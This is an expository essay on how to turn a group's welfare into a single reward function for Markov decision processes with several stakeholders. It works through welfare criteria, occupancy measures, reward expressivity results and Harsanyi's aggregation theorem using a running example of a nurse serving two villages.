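# Turning group welfare into a reward function: reward specification for Markov decision processes with many stakeholders

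## Stakeholders, rewards and welfare functions: the basic model

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that maximises the total reward.

Many decisions of this kind affect more than one party. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of a traffic-light controller that shortens the wait in one lane by lengthening it in another. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) takes a case from public health, in which an organisation can contact only a few of its beneficiaries at a time. One reward function favours older people, another favours people on low incomes, and a single policy has to serve both. The agent still maximises only one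 number per step, so the designer has to decide how to turn the welfare of the whole group into that number.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's well-known reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some scalar signal. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that, if this is right, any problem with several objectives can be converted into one with a single objective in two steps. The first is to choose a function that turns a list of values, one per objective, into a single value. This is an ethical choice with a long history in economics. The second is the mathematical problem of finding a reward whose sum over time reproduces that value, and such a reward may not exist.

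### One reward function, then several

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the process got there. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random and possibly with an eye to the past. Running a policy produces a trajectory ξ, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is the sum

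G(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its face value. If the process stops after a fixed number of steps, γ can equal 1 and the return is a simple total. Chance enters through the transitions and through the policy itself, so one policy can produce many trajectories. Its expected return J(π) is the average of G over all of them.

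With one reward function, J assigns each policy a single number, so any two policies can be compared. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call this ranking the policy order of the MDP.

Suppose there are n stakeholders, each with a reward function R₁, …, Rₙ on the same states and actions. Stakeholder i has a return Gᵢ and an expected return Jᵢ, so each policy now has a list of expected returns (J₁, …, Jₙ) instead of one number. These lists do not give a complete ranking of policies, because one policy may be better for stakeholder 1 and worse for stakeholder 2, and nothing in the MDP determines which matters more. Policies can still be partially compared: a policy is Pareto-dominated if another is at least as good for every stakeholder and better for at least one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that with only one party, the usual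 welfare criteria all reduce to maximising that party's own reward, which is why ordinary reinforcement learning could get so far without anyone addressing normative questions.

The literature calls stakeholders "agents", "principals", "participants" or "objectives", which obscures the distinction between those who make decisions and those who receive rewards. In the model here, there is one decision-maker, and the stakeholders receive rewards but choose nothing. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, describe a social planner with the authority to control the system, and leave out people who respond strategically to the planner's rules. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, have in mind a taxi platform that sets prices, dispatches every driver and cares how income is distributed among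 them.

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) surveys settings with several decision-makers, which raise other problems. Welfare functions also appear in these settings, but they serve a different purpose. In a game from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), two players receive nothing unless they both choose the same one of two options. One option gives them payoffs of 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. The first has the larger total, while the second is better for the worse-off player. Two systems that different companies trained on different welfare functions can therefore each insist on a different option and both receive nothing. A single planner may choose a bad criterion, but it cannot fail through this kind of disagreement.

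### A nurse and two villages

A small example is enough to show most of what follows. Each day for ten days, a nurse does one of three things:

| Action | Reward to village 1 | Reward to village 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Visit village 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Visit village 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Split the day | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Splitting the day loses a fifth of it to travel. Rewards are not discounted, and only the date changes from one day to the next, so the MDP effectively has a single state. Hall and colleagues use a related two-step problem, in which a controller either gives a task to one of two agents, at a cost of 10 to that agent, or splits it between them, at a cost of 8 to each.

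Suppose the nurse spends a days in village 1, b days in village 2 and c days split between them, with a + b + c = 10. The villages' returns are then a + 0.4c and b + 0.4c, which add up to 10 − 0.2c. Always visiting village 1 gives the return vector (10, 0), alternating gives (5, 5), and splitting every day gives (4, 4). Alternating Pareto-dominates splitting every day, but neither can be Pareto-ranked against always visiting village 1, which is better for village 1 and worse for village 2.

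### Welfare functions

A welfare function W supplies the missing comparison by turning a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into one number. The oldest is the utilitarian sum,

W(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ,

or, with a fixed weight for each stakeholder, the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Formally the weights add little. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), which studies an AI agent acting for several principals, notes that one can multiply each principal's rewards by the weight beforehand and then take the plain sum. For the nurse, the sum is 10 for (10, 0), 10 for (5, 5) and 8 for (4, 4). It is indifferent between serving one village all the time and serving both equally, since it counts days of care and ignores who gets them.

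At the other end is the minimum,

W(x) = min(x₁, …, xₙ),

often named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for giving priority to the worst-off. It scores the three vectors 0, 5 and 4. Its weakness is that everyone except the worst-off drops out of the calculation. If the nurse spends four days in village 1 and six in village 2, the result is (4, 6), and the minimum rates this no higher than (4, 4), although village 2 is better off by two and village 1 loses nothing.

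Leximin fixes this by comparing two vectors' smallest entries, then their second-smallest if those tie, and so on, so (4, 6) ranks above (4, 4). Among the three main vectors, (5, 5) comes first, (4, 4) second and (10, 0) last. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) applies this order to vectors of expected utilities. Leximin is a ranking rather than a welfare function in the sense above, because no assignment of single numbers to all real vectors reproduces it. For a finite list of outcomes, such as the nurse's possible schedules, we can represent it by numbering the ranks.

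The Nash product multiplies instead of adding:

W(x) = x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ.

The scores are 0, 25 and 16. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and Peng, 2022) uses the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product, which ranks outcomes the same way the product does. The paper notes that the logarithm of the geometric mean is the "proportional fairness" objective from resource allocation. Doubling any one stakeholder's return doubles the product, so the measure responds to proportional rather than absolute gains.

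The choice of zero point therefore matters. Stastny and colleagues use the version from John Nash's work on bargaining, which first subtracts from each xᵢ the value dᵢ that party i would get if negotiations broke down. Hall and colleagues, whose planner does not negotiate with anyone, subtract a worst-case benchmark such as minimal service. For the nurse, the natural benchmark is no visits at all, (0, 0). Even with that benchmark, ten days of care for one village scores the same as no care for anyone, which is odd, and the minimum has the same defect.

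Generalised Gini welfare sits between the sum and the minimum. Write x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎ for the sorted returns, choose weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0 that add up to 1, and set

W(x) = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎.

The weights attach to positions, not to people: the largest always goes to whoever is currently worst off. Tu and colleagues write the same thing as the smallest weighted sum obtainable by shuffling the stakeholders, which comes to the same because pairing large weights with small returns gives the lowest total. Weights (1, 0, …, 0) give the minimum, and equal weights give the average. With two stakeholders a line of algebra turns the formula into

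W(x) = 2w₂ · average(x) + (1 − 2w₂) · min(x),

so the only thing left to choose is how far to lean towards the worse-off village. With weights 0.7 and 0.3 the nurse's vectors score 3, 5 and 4. Raise the second weight above 0.4 and (10, 0) overtakes (4, 4).

The last family links several of the others. The p-mean is

Wₚ(x) = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

for any p up to 1 other than zero. At p = 1 it is the average. As p approaches 0 it tends to the geometric mean, and as p falls towards −∞ it tends to the minimum. The reason is that for p below 1 an extra unit counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. At p = ½, for instance, a small gain to a stakeholder at 1 has twice the effect of the same gain to a stakeholder at 4. Tu and colleagues parameterise the family by α = 1 − p, under the name α-fairness. They start from the additive form, the sum of xᵢ^(1−α)/(1−α), and rescale it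 so that a group in which everyone has c scores exactly c. The rescaling leaves the ranking alone.

Kim and colleagues define the p-mean only for strictly positive returns because, when p is below zero, a zero return such as village 2's in (10, 0) makes the formula divide by zero. As village 2's return shrinks towards zero, the score approaches 0 for every p ≤ 0. For positive p, the formula still works and gives 10 · 2^(−1/p), which is 5 at p = 1 and 2.5 at p = ½. The returns (10, 0) score higher than (4, 4) only when p is above about 0.76.

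| Criterion | (10, 0) | (5, 5) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Minimum | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Leximin (rank) | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Nash product | 0 | 25 | 16 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| p-mean, p = ½ | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |
| p-mean, p = −1 | 0 (limit) | 5 | 4 |

No criterion in the table ranks anything above (5, 5), though the sum ties it with (10, 0). The sum ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4) because it delivers two more days of care in total, but every other criterion ranks (4, 4) higher. Which criterion a planner ought to use depends on what comparisons between the villages make sense, which the formulas don't determine. The planner must also choose what to apply W to. The table uses ten-day totals, but W could also be applied to each day's rewards or to expected returns, and the ranking may change.

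### Occupancy measures

One more tool makes the mathematics of expected returns much simpler. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, on average and with discounting, the policy visits each pair of state and action:

μ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) ],

where the indicator 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Without discounting it is just an expected count. For the nurse it has three entries: the expected number of days in village 1, in village 2 and split.

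Each stakeholder's expected return is a linear function of these numbers. To see this, start from Jᵢ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]. At each step exactly one pair (s, a) occurs, so Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) equals the sum over all pairs of Rᵢ(s, a) times the indicator for that pair. Since Rᵢ(s, a) is a constant it comes out of the expectation, and what remains inside is the definition of μ. Hence

Jᵢ = Σ over (s, a) of μ(s, a) · Rᵢ(s, a).

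*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves this more generally, including for infinite state spaces. If the nurse's expected counts are m₁, m₂ and m₃, the formula gives J₁ = m₁ + 0.4m₃ and J₂ = m₂ + 0.4m₃.

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) stresses that the expected return is not in general linear in the policy. For example, a clinic might be able to open only if the nurse orders supplies one day and collects them the next. A policy that does each with probability q opens the clinic with probability q², so halving q quarters the expected benefit. The expected return is still linear in the occupancy μ, because q² is itself an entry of μ.

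A list of numbers is a possible occupancy measure only if its entries are non-negative and the flow balances: the total occupancy of a state s′ must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it, Σ μ(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a). These conditions are all linear and describe a convex set, which *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses to turn planning into a linear programme. The convexity can also be seen directly, because tossing a coin at the outset to choose between two policies gives the average of their occupancy measures.

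For the nurse, the set is the triangle m₁ + m₂ + m₃ = 10 with no negative entries, and the attainable expected returns fill the triangle with corners (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Maximising the smaller expected return means finding the largest z that satisfies z ≤ J₁ and z ≤ J₂ at some point in this second triangle. This is a linear programme, and its solution is z = 5, at the midpoint of the long side. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2022) uses occupancy measures in the same way to find fair policies in a known MDP. For the Nash product, it maximises a log-concave function over the convex set.

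Occupancy measures also discard information. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy. The memoryless policy picks action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) / μ(s), where μ(s) is the total occupancy of s. In their example, one policy repeats an action exactly n times and then stops, so all its trajectories have the same length. The corresponding memoryless policy stops at random, so its trajectories vary in length, but it has the same occupancy measure.

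The nurse can reach the expected counts (5, 5, 0) in at least three ways: by alternating, by flipping a fair coin every morning, or by flipping a coin only on the first day and staying in the chosen village throughout. All three have expected returns of (5, 5). Alternating gives exactly (5, 5) in every run, the daily coin does so in about a quarter of runs, and the single flip always gives one village ten days and the other none.

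## What it means for a reward function to express a group objective

A planner who has settled on a welfare function still has to write a reward function, and whether any reward function can express the group's objective depends on what "express" means. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward doesn't change how policies compare. On their account, a reward function gets its meaning from the ranking of policies it produces, so two functions that produce the same ranking mean the same thing. The planner must still decide how much of that ranking has to agree with the group's objective.

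### Making one policy optimal

The least demanding standard is that the reward function should make the planner's desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate show that this is always possible if the policy is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. The reward is 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. Following the policy then earns a total of 0, and any departure from it earns less.

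The nurse's schedule of visiting village 1 on odd days and village 2 on even days is a policy of this kind if the state includes the date. The reward is 0 for visiting the scheduled village and −1 for anything else.

A Markovian reward can't make a randomised policy the only optimal one. Suppose the planner wants the nurse to toss a fair coin every morning to decide which of two villages to visit. The expected reward of tossing the coin is the average of the rewards for the two visits, so it can't be higher than both. If tossing the coin is optimal, always going to village 1 is optimal too. Skalse and Abate give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where no Markovian reward makes playing each move with equal probability the only optimal policy.

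Writing a reward function for a deterministic policy is easy because the planner must already know which policy to reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) object in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if a goal is just a policy, the only computation left is to carry it out. The reward also doesn't depend on the welfare function used to choose the policy, since the nurse's reward would be the same if the planner had picked the same schedule by drawing lots.

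### Acceptable sets and rankings

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it, and study three kinds of task:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every policy in the set must be optimal and every other policy must be worse. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value, provided each beats every unacceptable one.
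- **A ranking of policies**, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- **A ranking of trajectories** of a fixed length, for example by whether they reach a goal safely in under thirty steps.

For all three kinds, they found the same example of a task that no Markovian reward expresses. The environment has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one state.

For the nurse, this is a two-day posting with one visit to each village. Write r₁(2) for the reward on day 1 for visiting village 2, and so on. The acceptable schedules earn

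r₁(1) + r₂(2) and r₁(2) + r₂(1),

and the schedules that stay in one village earn

r₁(1) + r₂(1) and r₁(2) + r₂(2).

The two acceptable schedules have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. This remains true with discounting, which only rescales the second day's rewards. The minimum and the Nash product, applied to two-day totals, both rank one visit to each village above two visits to the same village, so this very small inexpressible task is also a fairness objective.

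Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies can be the full set of optimal policies for some reward only if it consists of every policy that chooses from a fixed set of permitted actions in each state. To include both fair schedules, the permitted actions must include visiting either village on either day, so they also allow spending both days in the same village.

In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses any set of deterministic policies. Abel and Ho therefore overstate the 2021 theorem when they restate it as though every environment contained an inexpressible set.

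Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It first computes the occupancy measure of each relevant policy. Because a policy's expected return is linear in the unknown rewards, each requirement that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality. The algorithm then uses a linear programme to find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. If that margin is zero, the task cannot be expressed.

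For a set of acceptable policies, the programme only has to check the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any other unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it becomes optimal, and this sequence must include one of the policies already checked.

The running time is polynomial in the length of the task description, but that description can be very long. The nurse has three actions on each of ten days, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic schedules to rank. The reward also depends on the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

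They then ran the algorithm on randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This is a bad sign for fairness objectives, which often accept very different policies. In the two-day posting, for example, the two fair schedules differ on both days.

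### Why the ranking of imperfect policies matters

Skalse and Abate adopt the strictest standard, under which a reward expresses an objective only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the objective does. They reason that training seldom finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce instead.

The nurse's schedule reward shows how badly this can go wrong:

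| Ten-day schedule | Returns to the villages | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate, starting in village 1 | (5, 5) | 0 |
| Always village 1 | (10, 0) | −5 |
| Alternate, starting in village 2 | (5, 5) | −10 |
| Split every day | (4, 4) | −10 |

The highest-scoring schedule is fair, but an equally fair one gets the lowest possible score, well below a schedule that never visits village 2. A different reward could shrink these errors but not remove them. Together, the two alternating schedules contain the same visits on the same dates as "always village 1" and "always village 2", so the two pairs have the same total score, and the alternating schedules can't both score higher than both of the others.

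The argument is sound, but it supports a weaker requirement than matching the full order. The reward only needs to rank correctly the policies that training is likely to reach, so a planner with a reliable training method could ignore the rest. The best reason to require the full order is that usually nobody knows in advance which policies training will reach. Even the full order doesn't guarantee good results, because two rewards with the same order can differ in how easily an agent learns from them, a question Abel and colleagues set aside.

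The strict standard is also all-or-nothing, so it doesn't distinguish objectives that a reward can closely approximate from those where the approximation fails badly. Take generalised Gini welfare with weights 0.51 and 0.49, which for two villages equals 0.98 times the average plus 0.02 times the minimum. No Markovian reward ranks policies as this function ranks their expected returns. But a planner who rewards the average loses little welfare. The worst policy that is optimal for the average gives (10, 0), which scores 4.9 when the best possible score is 5. If the group's criterion is the minimum, rewarding the average can result in a score of 0 when the best possible is again 5. The standard counts both objectives as inexpressible. Skalse and Abate leave open whether there is a general bound on this loss.

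### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

Sutton's reward hypothesis, that rewards can capture every goal, is stated too loosely to prove or refute. Bowling and colleagues make it precise. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite record of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, at every step from some point onwards, the lottery it produces is at least as good. The discount factor may vary from one transition to the next.

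A Markovian reward fits a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. The proof takes the first four from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility and adds a new fifth axiom. Here the preference belongs to a group, so each axiom restricts what the group can care about.

**Completeness** means that the group must rank any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Pareto comparison is incomplete because it neither ranks (10, 0) against (5, 5) nor treats them as equally good. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the axiom excludes goals on which values such as happiness and justice are incomparable. A planner who scores every lottery with one number satisfies completeness.

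**Transitivity** forbids cycles. Majority voting can produce them. For example, if three villages rank three plans as ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A welfare function also satisfies transitivity, because it ranks plans by numerical scores, which can't cycle.

**Continuity** requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out absolute priorities. If village 1's expected return always came first and village 2's only broke ties, no benefit to village 2 could make up for even the smallest risk to village 1. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops this axiom. The reward then becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, and optimal policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward.

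**Independence** requires that if A is at least as good as B, then tossing a coin to choose between A and C is at least as good as tossing the same coin to choose between B and C, for any C and any bias of the coin. The rationale is that both tosses have the same chance of giving C, so only the difference between A and B should affect the comparison.

Suppose the nurse has one day, and the group is indifferent between a visit to village 1 and a visit to village 2. Mixing each option equally with a visit to village 2 turns the first into a fair coin toss between the villages and leaves the second unchanged. Independence implies that the group is also indifferent between the coin toss and the certain visit to village 2. But a planner who maximises the smaller of the two villages' expected returns prefers the coin toss, because that smaller return is 0.5 for the coin toss and 0 for the certain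 visit.

Guarantees cause the same problem. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward subject to a minimum level of another can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose the nurse must give village 2 at least four expected days and otherwise do as much as possible for village 1. Then (5, 5) is better than (10, 0), because (10, 0) breaks the guarantee. Mixing each equally with (0, 10) gives (2.5, 7.5) and (5, 5). Both mixtures meet the guarantee, so the preference reverses because the second is better for village 1.

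**Temporal γ-indifference**, the new axiom, is about the past. Put the same event t in front of two possible futures A and B. The strength of the preference between them may shrink, but only by a factor γ(t) that depends on the event and not on the futures:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)],

where u is the group's utility. So what happened yesterday can't change which of today's options is better. With one day to plan and no past, the group is indifferent between the villages, and the right-hand side is zero. If the nurse spent yesterday in village 1, a group that cares about equal totals prefers village 2 today, and the left-hand side is not zero. No value of γ(t) fits. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure of the "each action once" task to this axiom.

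They don't discuss fairness by name, but these examples show where it is likely to conflict with the axioms. If the group cares about the totals the villages actually receive, and the planner averages the welfare of those totals over trajectories, the first four axioms hold and temporal indifference usually fails. If the group instead cares about equal expected returns, independence fails.

The difference matters because adding memory to the state can fix only the first problem. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four axioms already guarantee a reward, equal to the change in utility at each step, but this reward may depend on the whole history, which memory can record. Memory can't fix a violation of independence, because the expected total reward of a coin toss between two outcomes is always the average of their expected totals, whether or not the reward depends on history.

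Whether a group should accept independence is an ethical question. A defender can argue that one village goes without a visit however the coin lands, and a critic can answer that the coin at least gave both villages the same chance. I doubt this disagreement can be settled mathematically.

### The "reward is enough" dispute

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues (2021) propose a bolder idea, that intelligence and its abilities serve the maximisation of reward. They distinguish this from the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can represent every goal. They ask instead which abilities emerge when an agent pursues some reward.

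The best argument in "Reward Is Enough" is that a rich environment makes even a trivial reward hard to maximise. An agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects would do better if it could find beaches, understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. The paper also cites AlphaZero, a program that learned Go with only wins and losses as its reward. It acquired skills that earlier researchers had tried to build separately, each with its own objective. On conflicting objectives, the paper argues that a single reward can represent weighted combinations and attitudes to risk, and that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward will cover the special cases.

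Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue the reverse of that last point in *Scalar reward is not enough*. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for lists also handle single rewards, but methods for single rewards do not also handle lists. They add that maximizing a weighted sum of the rewards misses some reasonable compromises. Suppose the nurse must repeat one action for all ten days, so that the possible returns are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None Pareto-dominates another. But splitting every day is never chosen, because it scores 4 under any non-negative weights that add up to 1, while one of the single-village schedules scores at least 5.

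Their strongest argument for learning about each objective separately when a planner has many stakeholders is accountability. The engineers who write a reward are rarely the right people to decide how to trade one group's interests against another's, and they are unlikely to get it right the first time. With separate objectives, an overseer can see what each village received, which a single total would hide, and can then revise the trade-off and switch to another policy, often without retraining.

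The two sides are partly answering different questions. The pebble argument may explain how a capable agent could arise, but a capable agent with the wrong ranking of policies would still serve the villages badly. The objection to weighted sums, however, doesn't apply to every reward that Silver and colleagues allow. In their model the environment emits the reward, which can depend on the whole history. Such a reward can express risk aversion and the welfare of realised totals, but not equal expected returns or absolute priorities.

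Using separate rewards does not remove the ethical choice either. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a deployed agent still needs a utility function or some other rule for trading off its objectives. Their proposal lets people inspect and revise that rule, whereas a single reward fixes it before training starts.

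## Why a fixed reward function can only express weighted sums

If a group's objective depends only on its stakeholders' expected returns, a Markovian reward can express that objective only when it amounts to a weighted sum of those returns. Skalse and Abate proved this for MDPs. Their theorem closely resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about groups choosing between gambles, and Harsanyi's is easier to follow.

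### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a set of possible outcomes and all the lotteries over them. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). Person i therefore has a utility function Uᵢ and ranks lotteries by its expected value.
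2. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms, so the group also has a utility function, W.
3. The group respects unanimity, which economists call the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

It follows that there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b with

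W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

The lotteries have known probabilities that everyone accepts, and the theorem fails when people hold different beliefs. In an MDP the first premise holds automatically, because the model represents each stakeholder by an expected return.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for two people that needs little more than a coin. They divide fruit between Ann and Bob, but the same steps work for the nurse's villages. Let W(x, y) be the group's utility when village 1 gets x days of care and village 2 gets y, and set W(0, 0) = 0. Compare two coin tosses:

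- heads gives (x, y) and tails gives (0, 0);
- heads gives (x, 0) and tails gives (0, y).

Under both, village 1 has an even chance of x days or nothing, and village 2 has an even chance of y days or nothing. Each village is indifferent, so the group must be too. The group values a lottery at its expected utility, so

½W(x, y) = ½W(x, 0) + ½W(0, y), and therefore W(x, y) = W(x, 0) + W(0, y).

It remains to show that W(x, 0) is proportional to x. Village 1 is indifferent between x days for certain and a gamble that gives ten days with probability x/10 and otherwise nothing. Village 2 gets nothing either way, so the group is also indifferent, and W(x, 0) = (x/10) · W(10, 0). The same argument works for village 2, so W(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y.

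Comparing the two coin tosses shows why the group's preferences cannot take equality between the villages into account. If x = y, the villages always fare alike under the first toss, while one of them always goes without under the second. A group that dislikes inequality would prefer the first toss. The third premise rules out this preference, because neither village has any reason to care which toss the planner uses.

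The first half of that premise, about indifference, is enough to derive the formula, but it allows weights of any sign. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's main argument in 1955 used only this half and that he suggested the stronger version in a footnote. Mongin and Pivato add that the weights need not be unique. For example, if two stakeholders have identical utilities, only the sum of their weights matters.

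*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about AI systems that would act on humanity's combined preferences, argues from the theorem that any rule other than a weighted sum risks a choice that everybody disagrees with. This is true of a rule that keeps the second premise. But a planner who maximises the smaller of the two villages' expected returns gives up independence instead, and never prefers a policy that is worse for both villages. One commenter on the post thinks most rules for combining preferences also give up independence, and that this isn't disastrous.

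The post's discussion also contains a case in which maximising the minimum does seem to hurt everyone. Options A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 4 to one person and 4, 1 and 0 to another. The planner will have to choose either between A and B or between B and C, with equal probability. Maximising the minimum selects B in both cases, so each person expects 1. Maximising the sum selects A in the first case and C in the second, so each expects 2. This is a good argument against applying the minimum to one choice at a time, but not against applying it to the expected returns of a whole policy, where it also selects A and C.

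### From lotteries to policies

In Skalse and Abate's theorem, an objective is any rule that takes the stakeholders' expected returns J₁, …, Jₙ and ranks all policies. Suppose some Markovian reward produces the same ranking, with the MDP's transitions, starting state and discount factor unchanged. Then there are weights such that the reward

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₙRₙ(s, a)

also produces it. The theorem does not assume that the objective is sensible, so the weights can be zero or negative. The requirement that the ranking depend only on expected returns replaces the Pareto premise, since it forces a tie between any two policies that give every stakeholder the same expected return.

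Skalse and Abate give two reasons why their result does not follow directly from Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem, as they state it, assumes finitely many outcomes, whereas an MDP can have uncountably many trajectories. It also covers every lottery over those outcomes, whereas an MDP's policies can produce only some of the possible lotteries over trajectories.

The second difference matters even in a tiny example. If the nurse has a single day, can also take it off, and cannot randomise, then a reward of 0.4 for splitting the day and 0 for anything else ranks the four options exactly as the minimum does. No weighted sum can do this, because it would have to score a visit to either village the same as a day off. Both weights would then be zero, and splitting the day would score zero too. Once the nurse may toss coins, the reward no longer matches the minimum either, because a fair coin toss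 between the villages earns 0 while the smaller expected return is 0.5. To extend Harsanyi's theorem to MDPs, one therefore has to show that the available policies provide enough randomness.

The proof uses occupancy measures. A policy's expected return under a reward R is a linear function of its occupancy measure μ, written R · μ below.

1. Suppose R expresses the group's objective. If two policies with occupancy measures μ and μ′ give every stakeholder the same expected return, the objective ties them, so R · μ = R · μ′. In other words, if every Rᵢ assigns zero to the difference μ − μ′, so does R.
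2. The same holds for any direction d in the flat space that the occupancy measures span, even if d is not the difference between two policies. Start from a policy that takes every action with some probability. Its occupancy measure lies inside the set and not on the edge, so adding a small multiple of d gives the occupancy measure of another policy. Because everything is linear, what holds for the small multiple holds for d.
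3. By a standard fact of linear algebra, a linear function that is zero wherever R₁, …, Rₙ are all zero is a weighted sum of them. The group's expected return is therefore w₁J₁ + … + wₙJₙ, possibly plus a constant, which does not affect the ranking.

Skalse and Abate's supporting lemma states that the whole set of occupancy measures is open, meaning that it contains none of its boundary points. This is incorrect, since the occupancy measures of deterministic policies lie on the boundary, but the proof still holds because its second step needs only one interior point.

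### Flat level sets

The theorem can be pictured geometrically. With one day to plan, the nurse's occupancy measures again form a triangle, m₁ + m₂ + m₃ = 1, with the three pure actions at its corners. A reward function gives each policy the score r₁m₁ + r₂m₂ + r₃m₃. Policies with the same score lie on a straight line across the triangle, and the lines for different scores are parallel.

Nonlinear welfare functions such as the minimum and the Nash product have contours that cannot match the parallel lines of a weighted sum. The minimum has L-shaped contours, with each corner where the two villages have equal expected returns, and the contours of the Nash product are smooth curves.

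| Policy for one day | Expected returns | Minimum | Weights 0.5, 0.5 | Weights 0.6, 0.4 | Weights −0.5, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always village 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Always village 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Fair coin between villages | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Split the day | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The minimum gives a score of 0 both to always visiting village 1 and to always visiting village 2. The fair coin lies halfway between these two policies in the triangle, so any Markovian reward that ties them must give the coin the same score. But the minimum gives the coin 0.5. So no Markovian reward can rank the three policies as the minimum does, even if it is unrelated to the villages' own rewards.

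Equal weights make the coin optimal, but always visiting village 1 then scores just as highly, even though it scores 0 under the minimum. Any other non-negative weights make visiting one particular village the only best action. No non-negative weights favour splitting the day. Negative weights of similar size do, but only because splitting wastes a fifth of the day and a planner with such weights wants as little care as possible. The second half of Harsanyi's Pareto premise excludes such planners.

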